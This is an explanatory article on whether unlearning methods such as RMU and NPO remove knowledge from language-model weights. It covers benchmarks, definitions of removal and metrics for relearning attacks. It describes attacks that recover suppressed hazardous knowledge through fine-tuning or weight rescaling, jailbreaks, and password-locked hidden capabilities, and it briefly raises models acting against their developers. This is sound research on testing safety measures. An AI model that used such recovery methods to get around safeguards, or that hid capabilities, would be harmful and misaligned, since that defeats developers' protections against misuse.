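# Testing whether knowledge has been removed from a language model's weights: recovery by fine-tuning, continued training and quantization

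## Background: how models are made to forget, and why a low test score does not settle it

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it loses chosen knowledge, or the influence of chosen training data, without retraining it from scratch. There are several reasons to do this with language models. European privacy law gives people a right to have their data erased, authors and publishers object to models that reproduce their texts, and developers want to release models that cannot help anyone build a weapon. Deleting the data and retraining would meet all of these demands, but for a large model it costs too much to do on request. Researchers have therefore devised cheaper methods that adjust the trained model. Some of these methods may remove the knowledge, while others may only stop the model from showing it, and an ordinary test of the model's answers cannot distinguish the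 two.

### Weights, training and loss

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Given a stretch of text, the function computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). To produce an answer, a program picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the function again. A model has the knowledge that the World Health Organization (WHO) dates from 1948 only in the sense that many weights together make "1948" more probable than "1949" after a question about the year; the weights contain no table of facts.

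Training sets the weights by means of a loss, a number that measures how badly the model predicts a given text. For an answer of n tokens the usual loss is

loss = −(1/n) × [log p(token 1) + log p(token 2) + … + log p(token n)],

where p is the probability that the model gives to each correct token, given the question and the tokens before it. A token with probability 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the sum, and a token with probability 0.01 adds about 4.6. Gradient descent works out, for every weight, which direction of change would lower the loss, and moves all the weights slightly that way. Each such move is one training step.

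Pretraining repeats this step over trillions of tokens, most of them from the web, and gives the model its language and most of its factual knowledge. Fine-tuning continues the same procedure on a much smaller set of texts. In *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) used the loss above to teach a pretrained model 4,000 questions and answers about invented people. After five passes over the set, the model answered most of the questions correctly.

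### How a fact can leave the answers and stay in the weights

*Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) also uses the WHO's founding date as an example, a fact that is harmless and hard to guess to the exact year. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gives "1948" a probability of 0.90 and "1949" a probability of 0.02. To remove the date, a developer fine-tunes the model to reply "I don't know", until that reply has a probability of 0.95 and the two years have fallen to 0.04 and 0.001. A test that grades the model's answers now gives it a score of zero. But "1948" is still forty times as probable as "1949", and only the stored date explains that ratio. Any later training that makes the model less inclined to say "I don't know" could bring the date back, even if no training text mentions the WHO.

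This is suppression, meaning that the knowledge is in the weights but does not show in the outputs. Knowledge is removed when the weights no longer hold it. Maini and colleagues describe a similar case, which they call an "illusion of forgetting", where the most probable answer changes to a wrong one but the right answer keeps its previous probability.

Reading the probabilities instead of the answers catches that case but not every case. A model computes its output in a sequence of layers, and a late layer can remove a difference between two years that the earlier layers still compute. A developer could also train the model to give a wrong year, such as "1949". A model without the knowledge would get about half of a large set of such two-way questions right, so a model that is almost always wrong must still have the right dates somewhere to avoid them so reliably.

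A model can also score low because unlearning damaged it more broadly. When Maini and colleagues asked one of their unlearned models about a fictitious author's plans, the reply broke down into repeating the word "running". A model this damaged fails questions about everything, so its failure on the facts it was meant to forget is weak evidence about what its weights hold.

In a stricter test, the tester therefore changes the weights and checks for the knowledge again. The tester may fine-tune the model, continue its ordinary training, or quantize it, which means rounding the weights to store them in fewer bits. Relearning is any training after unlearning that raises performance on the forgotten knowledge.

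### Four unlearning methods

An unlearning method usually uses two datasets. The forget set contains what the model should lose, and the retain set represents what it should keep. *LLM Unlearning Under the Microscope* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes twelve methods as minimizing the sum of a forget term and a weighted retain term. The methods differ mostly in the forget term.

Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training by changing the weights to raise the loss on the forget set. It is meant to roughly undo the steps by which the model learned the material, but it tends to wreck the model instead. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) showed why in *Negative Preference Optimization*. The loss has no upper limit, and examples the model has already forgotten keep changing the weights as much as before, until the model produces gibberish on every subject.

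Gradient difference adds a counterweight. It minimizes

−(forget loss) + α × (retain loss),

so that the model gets worse on the forget set while ordinary training on the retain set holds the rest in place. The number α sets the balance, and at α = 0 the method is gradient ascent again.

Negative preference optimization (NPO), the proposal of Zhang and colleagues, keeps the direction of gradient ascent and weakens the push as forgetting proceeds. Let r be the probability of a forget-set answer under the current model divided by its probability under the original model, the one before unlearning. The loss, averaged over the forget set, is

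(2/β) × log(1 + r^β),

where β is a positive setting. Each example then pushes with a strength of 2r^β/(1 + r^β) relative to gradient ascent. This strength is 1 at the start, when r = 1, and fades towards 0 as r shrinks. With β at 0.1, an answer that has become ten billion times less probable still pushes with about 18 percent of the initial strength, so the fading is gradual. In a simplified model Zhang and colleagues proved that the weights drift away from their starting point with the logarithm of the number of steps, where gradient ascent drifts in proportion to the number itself. In practice users often add a retain loss to NPO as well.

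Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) ignores the answers and works on activations, the intermediate numbers that each layer passes to the next. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, introduced it with the loss

‖h(forget text) − c·u‖² + α × ‖h(retain text) − h₀(retain text)‖²,

averaged over tokens. Here h is the activation at one chosen layer, h₀ is the same activation in the original model, u is a fixed random direction and c a scaling number. On forget-set text the first term drives the activations towards a large, meaningless vector that later layers cannot use, and the second keeps them as they were on everything else. Li and colleagues updated the weights of only three layers, and for that reason they wrote that RMU "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it".

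Three of these losses depend on the probabilities of answers, and the fourth depends on activations at one layer. None of them measures whether the weights still hold the fact, so training can bring any of them to a good value just by suppressing the fact.

### Three test beds

The ideal way to judge an unlearned model is to compare it with one that never had the knowledge. This model, called the retrained reference, is trained in the same way from the start, but without the forget set. It is usually too expensive to make, and the test beds differ in how they deal with this.

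TOFU, the Task of Fictitious Unlearning, provides a reference that takes little compute to make. Maini and colleagues had GPT-4 invent 200 authors, with 20 questions and answers for each, so that no model's pretraining data could have included them. They fine-tuned models on all 200 and set the task of forgetting 2, 10 or 20 of them. Because the facts enter only through fine-tuning, the reference can be made without new pretraining, by fine-tuning the same pretrained model on only the remaining authors.

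The comparison uses what Maini and colleagues call the truth ratio, which is the average probability of several altered answers divided by the probability of a reworded correct one, adjusted for length. For example, one question is which genre the invented author Carmen Montenegro mostly writes in. The correct answer is historical fiction, and an altered answer has romance. A statistical test then compares the distribution of these ratios in the unlearned model with that in the reference, and a p-value above 0.05 means that the test found no significant difference. Gradient ascent, gradient difference and two other simple methods all stayed below 0.05 even when the task was to forget only 2 authors. For 20 authors, the only method Zhang and colleagues tried that exceeded 0.05 was NPO plus a retain loss. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025), a paper on a different approach to unlearning,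 calls TOFU the field's de facto testbed.

*MUSE*, short for Machine Unlearning Six-Way Evaluation (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024), uses real text drawn from BBC news articles published after August 2023 and the Harry Potter novels. Its first three criteria are whether an unlearned model can still continue passages word for word, whether it can answer questions about them, and whether an outsider can detect that it was trained on them. The other three, which matter to the model's owner, are whether the model stays generally useful and whether the unlearning method can handle large forget sets and repeated requests.

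A model can fail the detection check if its loss on a text is too low or too high. Text from the training data tends to have a low loss, so a loss that stays low reveals that the model was trained on the text. A loss far above that of comparable unseen text also reveals this, because a model never trained on the text would assign it a higher probability. Lee and colleagues therefore score each method by its distance from the retrained reference, and only one of their eight methods avoided severe leakage. NPO did well at stopping recitation and answers, but it often failed this check.

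WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, is a set of 3,668 four-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry, so guessing would score about 25 percent. Li and colleagues applied RMU to Zephyr-7B, an open model with seven billion weights. Its biosecurity score fell from 63.7 to 31.2 percent and its cybersecurity score from 44.0 to 28.2 percent, while its score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, fell only from 58.1 to 57.1 percent.

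This knowledge comes from pretraining, which makes WMDP closer to real use than TOFU. But a retrained reference would require a second pretraining run without the hazardous texts, and Li and colleagues had no such reference. According to Fan and colleagues, multiple-choice scores can also overstate success, because they measure which option the model ranks highest and not what it would write freely. The benchmark and the methods are still in use. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction* (2026) applies gradient ascent, NPO and RMU to WMDP, and *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) compares a new method with RMU on the same questions.

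### Early tests by relearning

Researchers were testing forgetting by training the model again before these benchmarks existed. Deeb and Roger cite work on image classifiers by Golatkar and colleagues in 2020 and Tarun and colleagues in 2023. One measure is relearning time, the number of fine-tuning steps a model needs to regain its accuracy on the forgotten material. Another is how much accuracy the model regains when it is fine-tuned on a limited number of forgotten examples. If the knowledge returns quickly, it was probably never removed.

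Deeb and Roger object that "quickly" has no fixed meaning without a reliable baseline. An unlearned network's recovery in ten steps suggests hidden knowledge if an untrained network needs a thousand steps, but very little if it needs twelve. Slow relearning can also mislead, because some methods aim to make fine-tuning slow or difficult, and a model treated this way may still have all of its knowledge.

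Before 2024, few researchers had tested unlearned language models by fine-tuning them. In *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*, Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2024) surveyed 17 earlier works and found one that had done so. They then examined a well-known version of Llama-2 that Eldan and Russinovich had trained in 2023 to forget Harry Potter, by fine-tuning it on text in which generic words replaced the novels' names and terms. Eldan and Russinovich had GPT-4 grade how much familiarity with the books the model's continuations showed. On this measure, the model scored 77 percent below the original.

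Lynch and colleagues instead asked the unlearned model trivia questions. It did slightly better than the original model on those with short answers. They suspected that the familiarity measure was biased in the method's favor, since it gives higher scores for exactly the terms that the training had taught the model to avoid. The trivia result is strong evidence of suppression, because the test involved no new training and a model can rarely guess a short answer.

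They also trained simple classifiers, called linear probes, to read the right answer from the activations. On easy questions, the probes worked as well on the unlearned model as on the original. A failed probe shows much less about whether the knowledge remains. Li and colleagues found that probes on RMU models did little better than chance, and that an automated search for prompts failed to extract the knowledge in 2,500 steps, though it had needed fewer than 50 on the original model. Yet when they applied RMU to another model and then fine-tuned it on the cybersecurity forget set, its score recovered.

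Fine-tuning of this sort is less conclusive than it looks. Lynch and colleagues fine-tuned the Harry Potter model on 8,000 sentences from the first three books, about a tenth of the series, and its familiarity score came close to that of the original Llama-2. But those sentences also teach a model about Harry Potter, just as the cybersecurity forget set teaches it about cybersecurity. Neither team fine-tuned a model that had never seen the material on the same text, so neither could tell how much of the recovery was old knowledge and how much was new.

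## Stating the claim: three definitions of removal

A tester needs a definition of removal to decide whether a recovered score counts against an unlearning method. Researchers use three. Under the information definition, the unlearned weights contain no information about the forgotten answer. Under the relative definition, the unlearned model gains no more from further training than a reference model retrained without the forgotten data. The resource definition requires only that recovery take substantial resources. A model can meet one definition and fail another, so a developer's claim that knowledge "is gone" can't be tested until the developer specifies which definition they mean.

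### The information definition

Deeb and Roger base their definition on a counterfactual. Suppose the WHO had been founded in 1949 instead of 1948, and every training text gave the later year. Training on those texts would have produced slightly different weights. If unlearning removes the date, the resulting weights should not differ predictably between the two cases. They may still differ by chance, because training involves random choices such as the order of the texts.

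Let Y be the correct answer, treated as a random quantity, θ the weights after training, and U the unlearning procedure. The date is gone if and only if

I(U(θ); Y) = 0,

where I is the mutual information, the amount by which knowledge of one quantity reduces uncertainty about another:

I(U(θ); Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | U(θ)).

H(Y) is the uncertainty about the answer before anyone looks at the weights, and H(Y | U(θ)) is the average uncertainty that remains after a complete inspection. With two equally likely years, H(Y) is 1 bit. If inspection always makes one of the years 90 percent likely, about 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain and the mutual information is about 0.53 bits. If the mutual information is zero, someone who has the weights can guess the year no better than by tossing a coin, however much computing power they have.

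The suppressed model from the previous section, which still favors "1948" over "1949", fails. So does a model that always gives the wrong year. In a forum discussion of *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM*, a post about this work, Roger describes the same failure on a larger scale. If a developer replaced every fact about Harry Potter with its opposite, an attacker who noticed could swap the answers back.

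The definition works only for facts that a model cannot guess. For example, a model can work out that the WHO dates from after the Second World War if it knows that the WHO is a United Nations agency and that the United Nations dates from 1945. Its weights cannot keep those two facts and also have zero mutual information with the answer, so unlearning would have to destroy knowledge that nobody wanted to remove. Deeb and Roger therefore limit the definition to questions that are practically impossible to guess, such as the exact year the WHO was founded. This excludes much of what developers would like to remove. Deeb and Roger give the example of the ability to write code, which does not divide easily into independent facts.

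Where the definition does apply, it gives strong protection. Processing the weights cannot add information about the answer. If the weights contain none, further training on texts that are also uninformative about the answer cannot bring it back, whatever the settings. Recovering held-out forgotten facts, as a test described later tries to do, therefore refutes a claim of removal, but failing to recover them does not prove the claim, since a better attack might have worked.

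Testers also cannot measure the mutual information on a single model because, as Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, it is a property of the whole experiment of sampling data and training on it. A developer has only one set of weights, trained on data from the world in which the answer is 1948. In practice, testers ask about many facts and use the model's accuracy across them as a stand-in for mutual information.

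*Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) applies information theory to a model's outputs and activations, and counts a concept as unlearned when nobody can recover it from either. It argues that the model's last stage, which turns activations into words, can hide a concept that the earlier layers still represent. Activations are easier to examine than weights, but not finding a concept in them is weaker evidence of removal, as with the failed probes on RMU models.

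### The relative definition

Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025), in *From Dormant to Deleted*, compare the unlearned model M_U with the retrained reference M_R. Both go through the same further training A′ on the same data D, which consists of the retain set and, in some tests, part of the forget set. Unlearning succeeds if

score(A′(M_U, D)) ≤ score(A′(M_R, D)),

where the score is accuracy on the part of the forget set that D leaves out. The reference may improve too, since the examples in D can help it to guess the others. Anything the unlearned model gains beyond that is a sign of what it had kept.

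Siddiqui and colleagues worked with image classifiers small enough to retrain. For several unlearning methods, fine-tuning on the retain set alone raised accuracy on forgotten images from around 50 percent to nearly 100 percent, while the retrained reference stayed at about 50 percent. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) apply the same ideal to language models. They write that a perfectly unlearned model should be immune to benign relearning, which means relearning the forgotten answers from data that does not contain them.

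This definition allows for guessable facts. A reference model that was never trained on the WHO's founding date can still guess that it came after the Second World War, so an unlearned model that does the same has not failed. For the same reason, the definition can extend to skills, at least in principle. But a single training run can only show that a model fails. To pass, the model has to match the reference under every kind of further training that matters to the tester.

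The verdict also depends on which texts the developer leaves out of the reference model's training data. Suppose the forget set is one encyclopedia article that gives the WHO's founding year, and the developer trains the reference on everything else. Thousands of other web pages give the year, so the reference will still give it correctly, and the original model will pass without any unlearning. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) calls the goal of removing the influence of particular examples "untraining". The paper reserves "unlearning" for the more ambitious goal of matching a model that was never trained on any example of the concept. For the WHO's founding year, that means a reference trained without any page that mentions it.

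Triantafillou and colleagues concede that developers may be unable to list every such example. For some concepts, it is also unclear which examples belong on the list. In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) ask what a developer who retrains an image model without copyrighted pictures of Spiderman should do with photographs of people in Spiderman costumes at Halloween. A relative claim is incomplete until the developer has answered such questions.

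### The cost definition

The third approach accepts that someone may recover the knowledge and asks what it would cost them. *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation* (2026), which is about making published weights hard to fine-tune, defines the cost of adapting a model to a task as the minimum over all strategies that reach a target performance. Carried over to forgotten knowledge, the requirement is

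min { cost(a) : attack a brings the score up to p } ≥ B,

where p is the score that counts as recovery and B is the budget. The minimum is essential, because a slow attack proves nothing if a faster one exists. B may be a fixed amount, or it may be the cost of teaching the same knowledge to a retrained reference, which is the cost of learning it afresh.

B has an upper limit, because no defense can hold against an attacker with enough computing power to pretrain a comparable model or to rebuild one by distillation, in which a new model learns to imitate an existing one. *Locking Pretrained Weights* assumes an attacker with far less computing power than either method requires.

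The choice of unit matters as much as the number. Rosati and colleagues define recovery time as the first training step at which the expected loss on the attacker's data falls to a chosen threshold. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of filtering hazardous texts out of pretraining data, reports resistance to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens, but asks whether that is enough, since anyone able to run 100 steps could run a few thousand more at very little extra cost. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) estimates that even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

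A test that gives the attacker fine-tuning data and counts only training steps may leave out the attacker's largest expense. *Deep Ignorance* suggests that good fine-tuning data on a hazardous subject could cost tens of thousands of dollars and require considerable help from experts.

### A model with one weight

A toy example, adapted from a construction by Rosati and colleagues with invented numbers, shows how a model can meet one definition of removal but not another. The model has a single weight w, which starts at 0. It answers "1948" if w is 0.8 or more, "1949" if w is −0.8 or less, and "I don't know" otherwise. Each training step moves w halfway towards a target, which is +1 for a text that gives the year as 1948, −1 for a text that gives it as 1949, and 0 for any other text.

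Three training steps on texts that give the date as 1948 raise w to 0.5, 0.75 and then 0.875, after which the model answers correctly. To make the model unlearn the date, one developer trains it for ten steps on other texts. Each step halves w, leaving it at about 0.00085. Another developer sets w to exactly 0, the value it would also have in a retrained reference. Both resulting models answer "I don't know".

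The tester fine-tunes both models on texts that give the year. Both take three steps to answer "1948", because the shrunken model's starting weight of 0.00085 is too small to save a step. But that weight would have been −0.00085 if the original training texts had said 1949, so its sign still encodes the full bit of information.

| Definition | Shrunken weight (0.00085) | Erased weight (0) |
|---|---|---|
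| Information: the weight reveals nothing about the year | fails | passes |
| Relative: no more recovery than the reference under fine-tuning | passes | passes |
| Cost: at least as many fine-tuning steps as learning afresh | passes | passes |
| Cost: at least 100 fine-tuning steps | fails | fails |

The erased model has no information about the date, but it still fails the test with a 100-step budget because any model that can learn at all can learn one date quickly. Rosati and colleagues prove this more generally by constructing a model with zero mutual information that reaches the target in a single step. Zero information alone therefore cannot guarantee slow recovery. A test with a large fixed budget requires a model to resist being taught, which is different from having forgotten.

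The shrunken model passes two of the tests only because the attacker was limited to fine-tuning. An attacker who could also multiply its weight by 1,000 would immediately get the answer "1948", with no training data and almost no effort, while the erased model would still answer "I don't know".

Something similar happens in real networks. Rosati and colleagues trained a very small language model on a classification task, made it unlearn the task, and measured how many steps it took to recover. In one run it took 280 steps, while models that had never learned the task took about 75 on average, so unlearning seemed to have made recovery harder than learning from scratch. They then enlarged one group of weights and shrank another to compensate, which left the model's outputs unchanged, and it recovered in 25 steps. This was a single run, and a fair comparison would rescale the untrained models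 too. Still, it shows that the number of steps under one attack is not the minimum that the cost definition refers to.

### Is removal more than safety needs?

Deeb and Roger raise the objection that their own standard, removing information, demands more than safety strictly requires. A dangerous fact in the weights does no harm if nobody can extract it. A model that withstood every jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around its safeguards) would be safe from misuse through prompts even if no information had been removed.

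They reply that inaccessibility is hard to assess. Testers can try only the jailbreaks they think of, and their results have tended to overstate how robust models are. Deeb and Roger cite a model unlearned with RMU that held up well against many automated attacks, but people got the hazardous information out of it with handwritten prompts.

But nobody can verify removal directly either. Deeb and Roger acknowledge that their own fine-tuning test could miss knowledge, for example if unlearning had hidden each fact in a different part of the network. So the reply holds only if failing to recover knowledge by fine-tuning is better evidence of removal than failing to recover it by prompting. In the discussion of his post, Roger argues that it is, because attackers can gain a lot from a little fine-tuning, whereas finding jailbreaks is laborious, and because individual fine-tuning attacks are much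 harder for developers to patch than individual jailbreaks.

That argument would fail if someone learned to make models truly resistant to fine-tuning. As Roger describes, a developer could then train a model to produce hazardous information only when the prompt contains a password, and people without the password could not extract it even with full access to the weights. The model would pass the fine-tuning test for removal although the information was still in its weights. It might meet a cost definition, if the password were hard enough to guess, but not the information definition.

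A commenter on the post thought the test too strict for another reason. If a magical scalpel cut everything about Harry Potter out of a model, it might leave a hole of such a distinctive shape that a little fine-tuning on the novels would restore all of it. Roger doubted that this would be a false alarm, since a hole so easy to fill gives little assurance against misuse. He seems to be right about arbitrary facts. If the shape of the hole determines a missing date, the weights still carry information about that date, so the removal was incomplete. The objection is stronger for facts that follow from one another, as events in a plot often do. A reference model that had never seen the novels might also work out a good deal from a few chapters, and the relative definition would allow for that.

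### Open weights, interfaces and erasure requests

The objection is weakest for open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download and retrain. According to the survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), suppression can hold under ordinary conditions against people who only send prompts, but resisting people who have the weights requires a model equivalent to one that never saw the data. The survey calls this an open challenge for large models. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* identifies only one leading open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer reported testing it with adversarial fine-tuning before release.

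Even for open weights, a target weaker than zero remaining information can be defensible. If the most efficient recovery method takes as many resources as teaching the material to a model that never had it, the published weights give an attacker no head start. Resisting recovery for a fixed number of training steps does not establish this.

The objection is much stronger when the model is behind an interface. Users can send prompts but cannot alter the weights, unless the provider also sells fine-tuning. The provider can filter outputs, watch for suspicious accounts and respond when someone finds a jailbreak. It would still need these measures after removal. Bogen and colleagues stress that a model trained without certain data may still produce something similar by generalizing, or may use the missing information when a prompt supplies it.

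Still, suppression leaves the provider with risks that removal would not. The provider's own later training could accidentally restore the knowledge, and a thief who copied the weights could fine-tune them to recover it. Roger is also concerned with models that might act against their developers. An interface restricts what users can get from a model, but the model can still use the knowledge in its weights.

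People can have a right to have their personal data erased whether or not it is dangerous. The right comes from Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), but Bogen and colleagues say that its application to trained models is still under debate. If the complaint is that a company trained on someone's data without consent, suppressing outputs may not address it. Retraining without the data could be enough, even if the model can still infer things about that person from other people's data. This is the relative definition, with a reference model trained on everything except the data in question, and Triantafillou and colleagues accordingly class privacy deletion as untraining. In other cases suppression may satisfy the law. Bogen and colleagues point to a 2019 ruling in which the EU's Court of Justice required Google to hide search results in the relevant countries, but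 not necessarily to delete the underlying data.

*Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) addresses the prior question of whether a model contains personal data at all. In it, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which issues guidance to national privacy regulators, accepts that personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters. The EDPB considers a model anonymous only if the likelihood of obtaining such data, by direct extraction or through queries, is insignificant given "all the means reasonably likely to be used". It says regulators should weigh factors such as cost, time, available technology and the context of the release.

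This is close to a cost definition in which the law sets the budget. It does not require that no information remain. The same weights could pass while a company keeps them on its own servers and fail once it publishes them. A model that passes today could also fail later if someone finds a cheaper way to recover the data.

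## Choosing the comparison: what counts as recovery

Suppose that after some further training an unlearned model correctly answers 62 percent of a set of four-choice questions about forgotten facts. That score means little without a comparison. A model that never had the facts would guess some answers correctly and might learn others from the training, while the original model might reach only 65 percent after the same training. The tester can compare the score with that of the original model, a retrained reference, or another model that never learned the facts, or with chance. The original model gives the ceiling, and the other three estimate the floor, which is the score of a model without the knowledge. Any model used as a control has to go through exactly the same further training as the unlearned one.

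### The recovery rate and its floor

Deeb and Roger use the original model. They fine-tune both models on some of the forgotten facts, ask both about the rest, and compute

recovery rate = (score of the unlearned model after training) / (score of the original model after the same training).

Fine-tuning the original model as well is worthwhile because fine-tuning changes scores for reasons unrelated to forgotten knowledge. It can teach a model the format of the questions or damage the model slightly. Either effect would distort a comparison with an original model that had not been fine-tuned. For facts learned in pretraining, Deeb and Roger found recovery rates of at least 88 percent with every unlearning method they tested that left the model's other abilities mostly intact.

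It is tempting to conclude that 88 percent of the knowledge was still there. But a model that guesses among four options gets 25 percent right, and if the original model scores 70 percent, the guessing model has a recovery rate of 25/70, or 36 percent. The remedy is to subtract chance from both scores:

corrected rate = (U − c) / (O − c),

where U and O are the scores of the unlearned and original models after training and c is the chance score. With O at 70 percent, a recovery rate of 88 percent means that U is 61.6 percent, and the corrected rate is 36.6/45, or about 81 percent. The conclusion of Deeb and Roger survives this correction. Lower rates suffer more: a raw rate of 50 percent shrinks to 22 percent.

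Guessing earns a larger share of the original model's score when that model is weak. *Distance Is Not Enough* (Chen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) applied RMU to Zephyr-7B, which originally answered 44.6 percent of WMDP's cybersecurity questions correctly. The unlearned model scored 27.0 percent, which is 61 percent of the original score but only two points above guessing. After one pass of training on retain data, which did not include the forget set, the unlearned model scored 42.4 percent and the original model 43.0 percent. The unlearned model therefore rose from 61 to 99 percent of the original's score, or from 10 to 97 percent after correction for chance.

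Even after the correction, the recovery rate does not distinguish knowledge that came back from knowledge the model still showed in its answers after unlearning. When Chen and colleagues applied RMU to a larger model, Qwen2.5-14B, its cybersecurity score fell only from 58.3 to 47.9 percent. The corrected rate was 91 percent after retain-only training, but it was already 69 percent before that training.

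The other, more serious weakness is that the original model already knows the answers, so comparing against it cannot show whether the training taught them. Fine-tuning the Harry Potter model on the novels had the same problem. A high recovery rate is evidence of stored knowledge only if the training leaves those answers out, or if a control without the knowledge does not score similarly after the same training.

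### Chance and the never-taught model

A model without the facts may still score above chance, the convenient baseline. The wording of the options can give an answer away, general knowledge can rule some options out, and the training can reveal which kinds of answer are common. Putting a model that never learned the facts through the same training measures the combined effect.

Deeb and Roger ran this check on a dataset of random birth years for invented people. Their unlearning experiments used a model fine-tuned on the birth years. For the control, they took a model without that fine-tuning, trained it on some of the birth years and asked it about the others. Its highest score was 31.2 percent, which they take as confirmation that knowing some of the birth years does not help with the rest. The six points above chance are probably noise, since they put the uncertainty of their scores at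 up to 5.5 points and 31.2 percent was their best result. A tester who reports the unlearned model's best result should also report the control's best result. Using 31.2 percent instead of 25 percent as the floor lowers the corrected rate in the example above from 81 to 78 percent.

A never-taught model can also be a misleading comparison if it lacks more than the forgotten facts. A pretrained model that has never seen TOFU lacks the facts about the forgotten authors, but it also hasn't been trained on the dataset's style of question and answer. It may therefore gain less from the same training than a model that lacks only those facts, which would make the unlearned model seem to have kept more than it did. The retrained reference avoids this problem because it lacks only the forget set. It is also the natural control for free-text answers, which have no obvious chance score.

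### Excess recovery

Excess recovery is the unlearned model's gain minus the gain of the retrained reference:

excess recovery = (U₁ − U₀) − (R₁ − R₀),

where U and R are the scores of the unlearned model and the reference, and the subscripts 0 and 1 mean before and after the further training.

Chen and colleagues provide the numbers for a worked case on TOFU, using LLaMA-3.2-1B, a model with about one billion weights. They score forgetting by extraction strength. They give the model a question and the first k tokens of the correct n-token answer, and find the smallest k from which the model completes the answer exactly. Extraction strength is 1 − k/n, so a model that needs 15 tokens of a 20-token answer scores 0.25. A model that never saw the answer still scores a little above zero, because the last word or two of a sentence are often predictable.

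After unlearning, each model was trained for one pass over the retain set, the forget set, or both. The scores below are averages over three versions of the task, in which the model must forget 2, 10 or 20 authors.

| | Before training | Retain set only | Forget set only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model unlearned with RMU | 0.105 | 0.412 | 0.420 | 0.742 |
| Retrained reference | 0.064 | 0.063 | 0.081 | 0.071 |
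| Excess recovery | – | 0.308 | 0.298 | 0.630 |

With both sets, the RMU model gained 0.637 and the reference gained 0.007, so the excess is 0.630. The reference is needed because the training data contained the forgotten answers and could have taught them to the RMU model. The reference had the same training and learned almost nothing from those answers, so the RMU model's gain depended on knowledge it still had after unlearning.

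The retain-only result is easier to defend because the training data contained no forgotten answers, but the test is also easier for an unlearned model to pass. Chen and colleagues used RMU to unlearn 20 authors from a three-billion-weight version of the model. Its extraction strength then rose from 0.034 to 0.058 after training on the retain set alone, and to 0.075 after training on the forget set alone. The excess over the reference was less than 0.03 in both cases. Training on both sets together raised the score to 0.810, while the reference reached 0.075. A low excess after training on one kind of data is therefore weak evidence about what training on another kind would recover.

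Excess recovery also has a ceiling. In a longer version of the test, again with 20 forgotten authors but with the smaller model, Chen and colleagues kept training on both sets. After five passes, the RMU model had reached 0.936 and the reference 0.126, an excess of 0.835. After ten, the scores were 0.999 and 0.365, and the excess had dropped to 0.659 because the RMU model had no room left to improve while the reference was still learning. With enough training, both would know all the answers and the excess would be close to zero. The measure is informative only while the reference is still far from having learned the material, which is one reason the amount of training matters so much.

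### Gains depend on the starting point

The relative definition in the previous section compares final scores, while excess recovery compares gains. The two are connected by

U₁ − R₁ = (U₀ − R₀) + excess recovery.

For the RMU model trained on both sets, the final gap of 0.671 consists of 0.041 that was visible before training and 0.630 that appeared only after training. The second part can be small just because the first is large, so a tester should report both. For example, a method that does nothing has no excess recovery, because the model still gives all the answers before training.

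Chen and colleagues show how this can mislead a tester. They added random noise to many of Qwen2.5-14B's weights, without targeting any particular knowledge. The model's cybersecurity score fell only slightly, from 58.3 to 56.2 percent, and then to 53.5 percent after training on retain data. Their own unlearning method, which sets selected weights to zero, lowered the score to 42.9 percent, and the same training lowered it further to 41.7 percent. The noise looks more robust than their method if a tester considers only the change during training. Chen and colleagues call this robustness "vacuous" because the noise had not made the model forget anything.

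The problem also arises when comparing two methods that both partly work. If one lowers a score to 30 percent and relearning brings it back to 60, while another lowers it to 50 and relearning brings it to 62, the second has the smaller gain but the worse final result. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) addresses this by matching starting points. It saves a copy of the model after every pass of unlearning, applies the same relearning to every copy, and compares copies from the two methods that had almost the same accuracy on the forgotten facts before relearning.

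### When the reference regains facts too

The TOFU reference hardly changes because the dataset describes invented authors, and facts about one reveal little about another. Real facts are often connected. If a person's nationality has been removed from a model, and the model is later trained on where that person was born and went to school, it can infer the nationality even if no trace of it remained.

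*When Forgotten Facts Return* (Fazel, Maheri and Haddadi, 2026) measured this effect in knowledge graphs, which are databases of facts in the form (subject, relation, object). Its models are much simpler than language models. Each one stores a list of numbers for every entity and every relation, and uses them to rank the possible completions of an incomplete fact. The score for each fact is 1 divided by the rank of the correct answer, so a correct answer ranked fourth scores 1/4. The mean reciprocal rank (MRR) is the average of these scores over all the facts tested.

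In one graph of about 272,000 training facts, a random tenth were selected to be forgotten. The original model had a mean reciprocal rank (MRR) of 0.273 on those facts. A reference model retrained without them still scored 0.221, so a model could infer most of them from the rest of the graph. Unlearning therefore had only the remaining 0.052 to remove.

Fazel and colleagues then continued the training of each model on retained facts and on true facts that no model had seen before, but on none of the forgotten ones. They define leakage as

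Leak = [MRR(upd(θᵤ)) − MRR(θᵤ)] − [MRR(upd(θᵣ)) − MRR(θᵣ)],

where θᵤ is the unlearned model, θᵣ is the retrained reference, upd is the continued training, and MRR is measured on the forgotten facts. This is excess recovery under another name.

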